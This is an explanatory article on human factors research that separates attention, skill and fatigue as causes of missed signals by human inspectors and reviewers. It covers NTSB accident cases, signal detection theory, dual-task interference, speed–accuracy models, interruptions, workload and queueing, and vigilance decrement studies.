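# Attention, skill and fatigue as separate variables in human operators and reviewers

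## Why separate attention, skill and fatigue?

Human factors is the study of how people perform in technical systems such as aircraft, hospitals, power stations and factories. Much of the field concerns operators, people whose job is to monitor, control or check a system, such as radar controllers and radiologists. Operators sometimes miss things because their attention was elsewhere or time was short, because they lacked the skill to recognise what they saw, or because they were tired. Researchers have studied each of these causes since the 1940s, mostly in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and industrial inspection, but they still disagree about how far anyone can tell them apart.

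An aircraft inspection from November 1987 illustrates the difficulty. Inspectors at Aloha Airlines, in Hawaii, were checking the riveted seams of a Boeing 737's fuselage under a federal order. They found cracks in one seam, and the airline repaired it in two places. Investigators later judged that the inspectors could also have found other cracks between the repairs. Five months after the inspection, at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin's skin tore away and the decompression swept a flight attendant overboard. The fuselage gave way along a different seam, so the missed cracks did not start the break. But it is hard to explain why they were missed, because two inspectors had reportedly checked the seam they were in independently of each other.

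*Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, gives several possible explanations and does not choose among them. Time was short because Aloha flew its whole fleet by day and usually had no spare aircraft, which left only a few hours a night for maintenance. The job also required a great deal of attention. An inspector had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets from scaffolding, holding a bright light and sometimes roped to the hangar rafters to prevent a fall. At ten seconds per rivet, this would take more than three and a half hours.

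The inspectors' skill was also in doubt. The one who found the cracks that Aloha did repair had become an inspector that August, had learned on the job, and had taken one two-hour class on finding hidden damage. The colleague who trained him had taken only that class. The inspector who carried out the first inspection under the order could not tell investigators what to look for when checking an aircraft for corrosion. Fatigue may also have contributed, since Aloha did most of its maintenance at night, when people tend to perform worse.

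Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an airline that guesses wrong will spend money on the wrong one and go on missing cracks. If inspectors had too little time, the airline needs to keep aircraft on the ground for longer. An inspector who does not know what a crack looks like would gain little from the extra hours, and needs the formal training, apprenticeship and licensing that the NTSB wanted the federal regulator to consider. Training does not keep anyone awake at four in the morning, so for fatigue the board looked to work schedules that allow for sleep loss and the body clock.

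### What the three words mean

*Availability* is how much time and attention the operator can give the task. (It is unrelated to the "availability heuristic" in psychology.) *Workload* is how much time and attention the operator's tasks demand. *Competence* is the knowledge and skill the operator could apply when rested and unhurried. *Fatigue* is a temporary reduction in capacity caused by sleep loss, time of day or prolonged work.

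Attention, skill and fatigue change at very different speeds. Attention can lapse in seconds, such as when a phone rings. Fatigue builds over hours, and rest relieves it. Skill takes months to acquire and is not lost within a day. An investigator with more than one miss to examine can therefore use their timing to help identify the cause. An inspector who finds a certain kind of crack at ten in the evening and misses the same kind at four in the morning has not lost the skill in between. An inspector who misses it on every shift, early and late, probably never had the skill. A single miss has no such pattern, which is one reason accident reports so often end with a list of possible causes.

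The words "could apply" in the definition of competence also make it a capacity. An employer can measure that capacity only by removing the other two causes, which means testing a rested inspector in a quiet room with plenty of time. The result is an upper limit on the inspector's performance, and it doesn't measure how far below that limit the same inspector works on a night shift.

### Where effort stops helping

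In *On data-limited and resource-limited processes* (1975), Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow explain why trying harder helps with some tasks but not others. They treat the mind as having a limited stock of resources, such as processing effort and memory capacity, which tasks compete for. A task is resource-limited when putting more of these resources into it improves performance. It is data-limited when more of them makes no difference because the incoming information, or the person's knowledge, is too poor.

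The same task can be resource-limited at one level of effort and data-limited at another. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, reproduces Norman and Bobrow's curve of performance against resources. Performance is zero below some minimum of resources, then jumps to a basic level and climbs as resources grow, perhaps with a flat stretch on the way. Eventually it levels off for good, and after that only better data can raise it. Norman and Bobrow thought that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions". A hearing test is near the flat end of the curve. *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening* points out that a better working memory is unlikely to improve anyone's score on a hearing test, since the score depends mostly on whether the tones are loud enough for that listener to hear.

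Where does skill belong in this picture? The word "data" suggests something outside the person, but Norman and Bobrow also allowed for limits in the data that memory supplies. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, found the label too narrow and proposed "subject–task parameters" in its place. They wrote performance as a function of two things:

P = f(STP, R)

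Here R stands for the resources a person puts into the task, and STP for everything that is fixed for the moment, including the quality of the signal, the complexity of the response and the person's level of practice. Their example is someone counting roosters and hens in a barnyard. The light and the person's skill at telling a rooster from a hen are fixed, but the person can choose how much attention to give to the counting.

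In these terms, availability governs R and competence is part of STP. A novice who stares at a rivet for a minute instead of ten seconds may gain nothing, because a novice's performance can level off early. An expert in a hurry has not yet reached that point, so another ten seconds could help a lot. Fatigue has no settled place in the formula. It could reduce the total R a person has available, but it could equally belong in STP, because Navon and Gopher count the performer's temporary states among those parameters.

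Poor data can also cause a skilled, rested operator with plenty of time to fail. In 1996 an engine on a Delta Air Lines jet broke apart because of a crack in its fan hub that Delta's last inspection had missed. In this type of inspection, workers clean and dry the part and apply a fluorescent dye that seeps into any cracks, and an inspector then looks for the glow. The NTSB (2022) findings on the accident, an excerpt from the board's 1998 report, describe the crack as large enough to detect. They also raise serious doubts about whether the drying step reliably removes water from cracks and how well the developer powder covers the walls of holes. If either step failed, the inspector may have had no glow to see.

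The inspector may just as well have failed to search every surface, or have given too little weight to a faint mark because nobody expected cracks in that type of hub. The NTSB could not decide between bad processing, a failure by the inspector and "some combination of these factors". On fatigue, it said only that the length of inspections and of rest periods may affect inspectors, and that aviation had not studied this adequately. It called for tests that give inspectors representative parts with known defects and measure how well they find them.

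### Signal detection theory

The hit rate, the share of cracked parts that the inspector reports, is a bad score for such a test on its own, because an inspector who rejects every part scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which Wilson Tanner and John Swets put forward in psychology in 1954, addresses this by separating two quantities, how well a person tells signals from non-signals and how readily they report a signal.

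McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* introduces the theory with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour in a CT scan. The evidence for a tumour varies in strength from scan to scan. A few healthy scans look suspicious and a few scans with tumours look almost clean, so the two kinds of scan form overlapping bell curves when plotted by that strength. The radiologist sets a cutoff and reports a tumour whenever the evidence exceeds it. Reporting a real tumour is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting a tumour in a healthy scan is a false alarm, and passing a healthy scan is a correct rejection.

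Two numbers then describe the radiologist. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. (In medical screening "sensitivity" means the share of real cases detected, which is the hit rate, and the two senses are easy to confuse.) The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. At zero the radiologist leans neither way, and a positive value means a demand for more evidence before reporting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to compute such measures. For two bell curves of equal width, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

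d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

People new to the theory often confuse the two measures. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of research on long watches, describes a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false alarms with practice from day to day. The participant supposed that the observers' criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied that this was wrong, because a stricter criterion reduces both correct detections and false alarms. If correct detections rise while false alarms fall, the curves have moved apart, which means the observers have become better at telling signals from non-signals.

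Suppose an inspector sees 100 cracked parts and 900 sound ones, reports 80 of the cracked parts (80% hits) and wrongly rejects 90 of the sound ones (10% false alarms). Later, on a similar batch, hits fall to 60%. The table gives three possible explanations for the fall.

| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| The inspector demands more evidence | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
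| The inspector tells cracked from sound less well | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| The inspector attends to only 75% of parts | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

If false alarms drop to 3%, sensitivity is unchanged (the difference of 0.01 is rounding) and the criterion, c, has risen. The inspector still sees the cracks but has stopped reporting the doubtful ones. If false alarms stay at 10%, sensitivity has fallen to about 1.53. In this case c also rises, even though the inspector rejects sound parts at the same rate as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves get closer together.

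In the last row, the inspector is as good and as cautious as at the start, but leaves a quarter of the parts unexamined and reports nothing on those. Hits become 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, and false alarms become 0.75 × 10%, or 7.5%. With those rates in the formulas, sensitivity seems to have dropped to about 1.69 and the criterion seems to have gone up, although neither has changed. The psychologists Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised the possibility of an observer who is simply not attending in 1963, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that spells of this kind are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. This is because there are three unknowns (sensitivity, criterion and the share of parts attended to) and only two observed rates.

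So a hit rate alone is not enough to identify the cause of a decline. Adding the false-alarm rate narrows the possible causes, but not always to one. Small samples make the causes harder to distinguish. With 100 sound parts instead of 900, the three explanations predict 3, 10 and 7 or 8 false alarms, and such counts will often shift by three through chance alone.

A related problem arises with very careful operators, as *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes for laboratory studies of long watches. Suppose the inspector starts with only 2 false alarms in 900. A stricter criterion that lowered hits to 60% would cut the expected number of false alarms to roughly zero, while a loss of sensitivity could leave it at 2. That difference is too small to identify the cause from one batch, and many real inspection jobs have false-alarm rates about that low.

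Poor skill lowers d′, but fatigue or a fan hub that wasn't dried properly can lower it too. A low d′ therefore doesn't establish that an inspector lacks skill. The criterion is also hard to attribute to a single cause. As the NTSB remarked in the Aloha case, an inspector who has looked at a thousand rivets without finding a crack comes to expect none. Even a skilled, rested and attentive inspector may then want stronger evidence before reporting one.

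### An analyst's tool

The division into availability, competence and fatigue is therefore best treated as a tool for analysts, since nobody has shown that the mind has three corresponding parts. Engineers who estimate the chance of human error list available time, training and fitness for duty as separate conditions, or performance shaping factors, because a plant can change one without changing the others. An airline would find the division useful for much the same reason.

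Some phenomena fit more than one heading, and the main example is the effect of time on task, meaning how long someone has worked since the last break. People watching for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as time on task grows, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, call it a prevalent example of cognitive fatigue. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* treats it as a matter of attention. Both labels are defensible, because prolonged work is by definition one of the sources of fatigue, and a watcher whose mind has wandered is giving the task less attention, tired or not.

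The remedies also leave the cause of the decline in vigilance unclear. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, which looks like recovery from fatigue. But telling people how well they were doing could have the same effect without any rest. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still regard the cause as unexplained after more than 75 years of work.

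The idea of mental resources is also imprecise. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* objects that the word is a metaphor covering both attention and mental effort, which researchers struggle to separate or measure. A theory in which demanding work uses up resources also does not explain why people's minds wander when they have little to do except watch a screen. These are fair criticisms of resources as an explanation, but they matter less for Norman and Bobrow's practical test, which only requires giving the operator more time or fewer distractions and seeing whether performance improves.

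## How do limited time and divided attention cause errors?

Operators usually have more than one thing to do. A controller watches a screen while talking on a radio, and a radiologist reads a scan while a phone rings. Psychologists disagree about why a second task makes performance worse. Some think all tasks draw on a single pool of mental effort, while others think different kinds of task draw on separate pools. Still others think one step in thinking can handle only one task at a time, so the other task has to wait.

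### Three accounts of divided attention

In *Attention and Effort*, Kahneman (1973) equated attention with effort, which people have in limited supply at any moment and can divide fairly freely among activities. Two tasks, even of different kinds, interfere when together they demand more effort than the person can supply. A driver chatting to a passenger, for example, will usually stop talking to turn into traffic. Kahneman accepted that tasks also interfere when they need the same mechanism, as when someone tries to say two things at once.

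Kahneman also argued that people have little control over how hard they work at a task once they start it. Multiplying 83 by 27 mentally takes more effort than remembering four digits for ten seconds, and he doubted that anyone could work as hard at remembering the digits even to save their own life. He and two colleagues tested the idea with small stakes, rewarding or fining people either two or ten cents a trial and measuring their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The larger stake had a marginal effect on pupil size during an easy task and none during a harder one, and task difficulty mattered much more. Kahneman called the study far from conclusive. If he was right, telling operators to concentrate harder will achieve little. He also thought that people have less attention left for their surroundings as their main task gets harder.

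A single pool of attention does not easily explain why people can do some pairs of demanding tasks together better than others. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes comparing more than 50 experiments, partly to find cases where making one task harder did not worsen performance on the other. He concluded that perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out actions. Spatial and verbal work also use different resources, as do hearing and sight. He later added a division within sight, between the sharp central vision used for reading and the wide-field vision that helps drivers stay in their lane. Two tasks should interfere less when they share fewer of these resources, though listening to speech and reading, for example, may still interfere somewhat because both use language.

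Wickens and his colleagues turned this into a simple score. They give each task 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and add the two scores. They then add one point for each of the four kinds of resource that the tasks share. Two difficult tasks that share all four score 8.

They tested a version of the score in a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting a second task (by sound, on a high display or on a low one). Across these nine combinations, a small sample, the score accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the second task harmed responses to unexpected hazards, and for 92% of the variation in performance on the second task. The score failed to predict how well drivers kept to their lane. According to Wickens, this was because drivers protected lane keeping at the expense of everything else, and because their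 wide-field vision, which that version of the score left out, let them steer while glancing down. He also warns that designers can use such models to rank designs, but not to determine whether performance will be good enough.

The evidence for a bottleneck comes from tasks that take less than a second. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) describes the basic experiment, in which people respond separately to two signals presented in quick succession, such as a tone and then a letter. As the gap between the signals gets shorter, people take longer to respond to the second. At short gaps, removing a millisecond from the gap can add about a millisecond to the response time. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Pashler proposes that people can perceive one signal while dealing with another, but can choose only one response at a time.

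He compares this to a bank with a single teller. A customer who is slow at the window delays the next customer, but one who counts the money slowly afterwards does not. The next customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly without losing any time, because the teller is still busy. Likewise, making the letter fainter, and so slower to recognise, should delay the response to it less when the person is still busy with the tone. Several experiments have confirmed this. This result is hard to explain if the tasks simply share effort, because a fainter letter should then delay the response at least as much when the person is busy as when they are not.

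In one experiment, Pashler and Christian tested whether making a movement also delays the other task. People responded to one signal by pressing either one key or three keys in sequence, and to another by speaking. The three-key sequence took about 489 milliseconds longer to finish but delayed the spoken response by only 64 milliseconds. Kahneman had thought that mental work demands more effort as it gets closer to the response, which implies that the extra key presses should have interfered more. The bottleneck account predicts no delay, and Pashler suggests that the 64 milliseconds came from a few trials in which people had to correct their key presses.

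Practice does not necessarily remove the delay. In *Central interference in driving*, people in a simulator braked when the car ahead showed its brake lights, and they braked more slowly when another task came just before. Their performance on the other task depended heavily on whether they saw or heard its signal and whether they answered by hand or by voice. Both theories may therefore be partly right, with a bottleneck delaying braking and competition for eyes and hands affecting the other task.

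The strongest evidence against a fixed bottleneck comes from *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001), which trained eight students and later excluded one who made too many errors. The students named the pitch of a tone as "one", "two" or "three" while pressing a key to show where a letter appeared on a screen. The experimenters told them to treat the tasks as equally important and paid them for speed. In the second session, doing both tasks at once slowed responses to the tone by 121 milliseconds. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, it slowed tone responses by only 11 milliseconds and key presses by 4, and neither difference was statistically reliable.

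Schumacher and colleagues then told the same students to answer the tone first every time, and presented the letter slightly later. The delay came back, and errors on the key task rose from 2.6% at the longest gap between tone and letter to 12% at the shortest. Some of the delay that psychologists had attributed to a fixed limit may therefore come from instructions about which task has priority.

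However, the key task was very easy, and students may have chosen the key before they needed to choose the word. With a harder key task and new students, some still learned to do both tasks with almost no delay, but others did not. After six sessions, the average delay on the tone task was still 96 milliseconds. An operator who has to make two unfamiliar decisions at once will probably have to delay one of them.

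### Speed and accuracy

A few tenths of a second matter to a driver, but a reviewer who has minutes for each item must instead decide when to stop looking. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes how a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence a little at a time. The running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer. The person responds when the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Better evidence makes the total drift faster. If the boundaries are close together, the person answers sooner but is more likely to reach the wrong one by chance.

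A random walk shows the size of the effect. Suppose the total starts midway between two boundaries that are *a* steps apart, and each step goes towards the correct answer with probability *p* and towards the wrong one with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The chance of a correct answer, *P*, and the average number of steps, *N*, are:

P = 1 / [1 + (q/p)^(a/2)]

N = (a/2)(2P − 1) / (p − q)

The first three rows of the table use settings from Ratcliff and McKoon's own illustrations.

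| Chance that a step goes the right way | Distance between boundaries | Average steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 48 | 98% |
| 55% | 20 | 76 | 88% |
| 55% | 12 | 32 | 77% |
| 60% | 12 | 25 | 92% |

With the weaker evidence, moving the boundaries from 20 steps apart to 12 more than halves the response time and lowers accuracy from 88% to 77%. With better evidence, which might come from greater skill or a clearer image, a person in a hurry is both faster and more accurate than a careful person with weak evidence. Response times help to identify the cause of a rise in errors, because people answer faster when they have moved their boundaries closer together and more slowly when their evidence has got worse.

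Time pressure affects the boundaries because a person can change them at will. A hurried reviewer cannot make the image clearer or become more skilled, but can settle for less evidence. In one of Ratcliff and McKoon's experiments, 14 students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. They read instructions to be as fast as possible before some blocks of trials and as accurate as possible before others. The model fitted both sets of results with the same drift rates. Only the distance between the boundaries had to differ, at 0.152 under the accuracy instructions and 0.109 under the speed instructions. Being careful added 120 to 200 milliseconds to typical response times and at most 6 percentage points to accuracy.

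Sensitivity (d′) can fall when a person is in a hurry, even if the evidence is as good as before. It is calculated from hits and false alarms, which record only final answers, and answers based on less evidence are more often wrong. A test under time pressure can therefore make skilled reviewers look unskilled. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) asked people to judge which way a striped patch was tilted. Most of them averaged a d′ of about 0.93 when they answered in 384 milliseconds and 0.15 when they answered in 277.

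The same experiment showed that moving the boundaries does not fully explain the results. Twenty people each completed 5,000 trials, at five levels of speed pressure and five levels of difficulty. A model in which speed pressure changed only the boundaries could not reproduce the results, including a difference in speed between wrong and right answers that fell and then rose as the pressure eased. When Rafiei and Rahnev let every part of the model vary, speed pressure affected all of them, and the fit was still imperfect. Dambacher and Hubner (2015) had already cited reports that a simple trade-off does not generally hold under time pressure.

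One possible explanation is that people under extreme pressure sometimes guess before they have processed the evidence. A 2021 paper by Ratcliff explains such effects as a mixture of ordinary decisions and fast guesses. The quality of evidence probably survives moderate pressure in simple tasks, but neither side's experiments involve anything like an X-ray or an inspection report. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-step decisions that take up to about a second and a half. The model is only an analogy for a reviewer who spends three minutes on an item and may have to search and reason. Such a reviewer may save time by skipping part of the search, which also makes the evidence worse.

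### Interruptions

An interruption takes time, and it can also cause errors after it ends. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick gave people a task with a fixed sequence of steps, each with its own rule. One step, for example, was to press a key to show whether a letter was nearer the start or the end of the alphabet. According to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*, 300 undergraduates took part. Occasionally the computer interrupted them by making them type some letters before they could go on.

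Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people did the wrong step next, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase. People had lost their place but could still apply the rules correctly, so neither skill nor general alertness had failed. Altmann (Medical Xpress, 2013) attributes the errors to the shift of attention, noting that the shorter interruptions lasted no longer than a single step of the task. People rarely did the wrong step when uninterrupted, so the absolute increase was small, but it would matter more in a procedure where skipping a single step can cause harm.

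In a 2010 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses of medication. Nurses made at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a wrong drug, in about 25% of the doses without interruptions and about 39% of those with three interruptions. Most of the errors were minor. The researchers did not assign interruptions at random, so some of the difference may come from busy wards or difficult patients, which could cause both more interruptions and more errors.

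Interruptions can also affect judgement in tasks with no fixed sequence of steps. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* suggests that people who returned to an interrupted decision remembered part of the information they had already gathered and combined it with what they looked at next. A reviewer who returns to a half-read file may therefore decide on less evidence than the time spent on it would suggest. The paper also notes that studies of interruptions have had mixed results, although most have found harm.

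Nuclear engineers also distinguish interruptions from a shortage of time. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a collection of error data by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US nuclear regulator, puts multitasking, interruption and distraction in one table and time pressure and stress in another. The two problems also need different remedies, because a longer deadline does not prevent interruptions.

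### Measuring workload

An operator with spare capacity, which Wickens calls "residual capacity", can take on extra work without any visible change in performance. Performance breaks down when demand exceeds the operator's total capacity. Error rates on the main job are therefore a poor warning of overload, because they may not rise until the spare capacity is gone.

A secondary task is one way to measure an operator's spare capacity. For instance, the experimenter asks the operator to press a button whenever a light comes on, but to give priority to the main job. If the operator responds to the light more slowly or misses it more often, the main job is probably using more capacity. The choice of secondary task matters if Wickens is right about separate resources. A light competes with a visual job, but a tone might not, so an experimenter who used a tone could conclude that an overloaded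 radiologist had attention to spare. The secondary task also adds work, which makes it awkward to use in a real control room.

Researchers can instead ask the operator about workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, how frustrating it was and how well it went. For each of the 15 possible pairs of these six scales, the operator then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, and the weighted average of the ratings gives a score from 0 to 100. Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings.

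Someone who decides to try harder may perform better but also rate the work as more demanding. Two operators may make equally few errors even though one is close to the limit of their capacity. An overall workload rating does not identify which resource is in short supply, and Wickens says the same of physiological measures such as pupil size, which also reflect general demand. Researchers have not found a single scale on which they could draw a "red line" between enough capacity and too little. A manager who wants to know whether operators are near that line will probably need their ratings, their performance and some measure of spare capacity.

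### How busy is too busy?

A simpler measure is utilisation, the share of working time in which the operator is busy. Suppose a reviewer takes 3 minutes per item on average, and so can handle 20 items an hour. Sending 19 an hour keeps the reviewer busy 95% of the time, but items will wait a long time if they arrive at random and some take much longer than others.

In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average time an item spends in the system, including the review itself, is:

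T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can handle 20 items per hour and 15 arrive, T is 1/(20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes. If 19 arrive, T is one hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average items in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 2.3 | 10 minutes |
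| 15 | 75% | 3 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 60 minutes |

Queues form because items arrive in bunches and a few take a long time to review. If an item arrived exactly every four minutes and took exactly three to review, nothing would ever wait. A reviewer cannot save idle minutes for later, so only spare capacity can clear a backlog. At three minutes per item, a reviewer can handle 20 items an hour, which leaves room for five more at 15 arrivals an hour and just one more at 19. The formula assumes that review times vary a great deal, following an exponential distribution. If every item took exactly 3 minutes and only the arrivals were random, the average time in the system would be 7.5 minutes at 15 arrivals an hour and 31.5 minutes at 19.

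Small changes in review time have large effects when the reviewer is this busy. At 19 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 3 minutes to 2.5 reduces the time in the system from 60 minutes to 12. This strongly tempts the reviewer to settle for less evidence, particularly because everyone can see the queue shrink and the extra misses may not come to light for months. Interruptions that add half a minute to each 3-minute review raise the time in the system from 12 minutes to 28 at 15 arrivals an hour. At 19 an hour, they would make the queue keep growing.

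Research on people who supervise several vehicles suggests that their performance also drops well before they are busy 100% of the time. In a study Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, they did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

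The 70% figure is a useful warning, but it comes from a particular simulation. Busy time is also hard to define, because an operator who is watching and thinking can look idle. In the queueing model, waiting times grow smoothly with utilisation, with no sudden change at 70%. An office that reviews loan applications can let items wait for half an hour, and might run at 90% if its staff could maintain the quality of their work, but someone redirecting missiles needs far more spare time.

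### Too little work

Cutting the workload as far as possible isn't safe either. Kahneman assumed that people have less capacity available when their arousal is low. In his example, a teacher's voice makes a schoolboy drowsy, so the boy "has less attention to pay". On this view, an operator with almost nothing to do could respond slowly when something happens, even though nothing else is competing for attention.

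In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton gave drivers a secondary task in a simulator that could automate more or less of the driving, and recorded how long they looked at the task. As the automation took over more of the driving, drivers got fewer answers right for each second of looking. Young and Stanton took this as evidence that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. Another possible explanation is that drivers with spare time saw no need to hurry.

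In a four-hour simulation that Cummings and colleagues reported in 2013, people supervised several unmanned vehicles and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted for almost half the time, and found it harder to keep their attention on the task as the hours passed. Quiet shifts are often long, so the effect of having little to do is difficult to separate from the vigilance decrement. Distraction did not always lead to poor performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second-best did well by switching back to the task at regular intervals.

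## Why are rare signals missed, and does it get worse during a long watch?

British airborne radar operators in the Second World War missed some of the German submarines they were watching for on a screen, though the job looked easy. In 1943 Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth also wanted to determine the best length for an operator's shift.

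### The clock test

Mackworth imitated the radar screen with a six-inch pointer against a plain white background. The pointer moved round in regular jumps, like the second hand of a clock, and occasionally jumped twice as far. Participants watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and Martín-Arévalo, 2025) describes a steep drop in detections during the first half hour and a slower decline after that. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

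Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Even fresh observers missed about 15% to 30% of signals, so the length of the watch explains only some of the misses.

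A half-hour break, feedback or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in detections. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins had people watch a similar clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

### More cautious or less able?

Signal detection theory made it possible to test whether watchers became more cautious (a stricter criterion) or less able to tell signals from non-signals (a lower d′) during a long watch. In 1963, two pairs of researchers applied it and reached opposite conclusions.

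Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded from one study that people's criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter during a watch. The evidence was odd because detections had not fallen. In 1965 they ran another study, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds. After each flash, participants said whether it was slightly brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Confidence ratings show how the same person would perform at several criteria, which gives a better estimate of sensitivity than a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Broadbent and Gregory again found no loss of sensitivity.

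Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly except for occasional brief pauses. They found that sensitivity fell during the watch, even in a forced-choice version where participants had to pick out the signal from a set of alternatives. Greater caution cannot explain the decline in that version, because participants could not stay silent when in doubt.

Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the conflict. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman tested the effects of pace and memory together. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, so they had to remember its usual loudness. Within each task, some people heard 15 sounds a minute and others 30. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups during the watch, which suggests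 that participants became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 tones a minute.

Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in a 1995 meta-analysis. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the great majority of conditions, including many that did not combine a fast pace with a load on memory. At a faster pace, the losses were larger in some kinds of task and slightly smaller in others.

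In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many of these losses in sensitivity were not real. Observers in most modern tests make almost no false alarms, so if they become more cautious, only their hit rate can fall. Suppose an observer makes no false alarms at the start or the end of a watch, and hits drop from 90% to 75% purely through caution. The formula for sensitivity, d′, does not work with a false-alarm rate of zero, so the researcher substitutes the same small number for both periods. The whole drop in hits then counts as lost sensitivity, and d′ falls by z(0.90) − z(0.75), or 0.61.

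Thomson and his colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures, such as the names of animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but not when they counted only targets and lures. The criterion still became stricter in that second analysis.

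Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in 2017, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, that the lures had changed the task. With three kinds of word, a person may need one criterion to tell objects from animals and another to tell lures from targets, but the usual formulas assume only one. The researchers also distrusted a 12-minute test taken online in uncontrolled settings. Their strongest objection was that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion as well. In the example above, the observer's criterion rose by 0.61, but the formula for c gives a rise of only 0.30.

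Later evidence supports Thomson's warning. In a large 2021 study by Fernando Luna and colleagues, sensitivity appeared to fall only in people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero. But this problem does not affect forced-choice tests, so it does not explain Jane Mackworth and Taylor's result. Sensitivity may really fall in some tasks, but a low d′ late in a watch is weak evidence of this when the observer hardly ever makes a false alarm.

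### Detecting lapses

Hit and false-alarm rates alone also cannot reveal lapses, moments when the operator does not process the task at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021) addressed this in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* by varying signal strength. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against signal strength gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A more cautious observer needs stronger signals before saying yes, so the whole curve moves sideways. If the observer gets worse at telling signals from non-signals, the curve becomes less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who is not attending will miss even an obvious signal.

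Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, write the same idea as a formula, which in simpler letters is:

P(yes) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k) / s) + L × g

Here x is the strength of the evidence on a given trial, k is the observer's cutoff, and s is the size of the random error in the observer's judgement. L is the chance of a lapse, and g is the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For a very strong signal Φ is almost 1, so any remaining misses must come from lapses.

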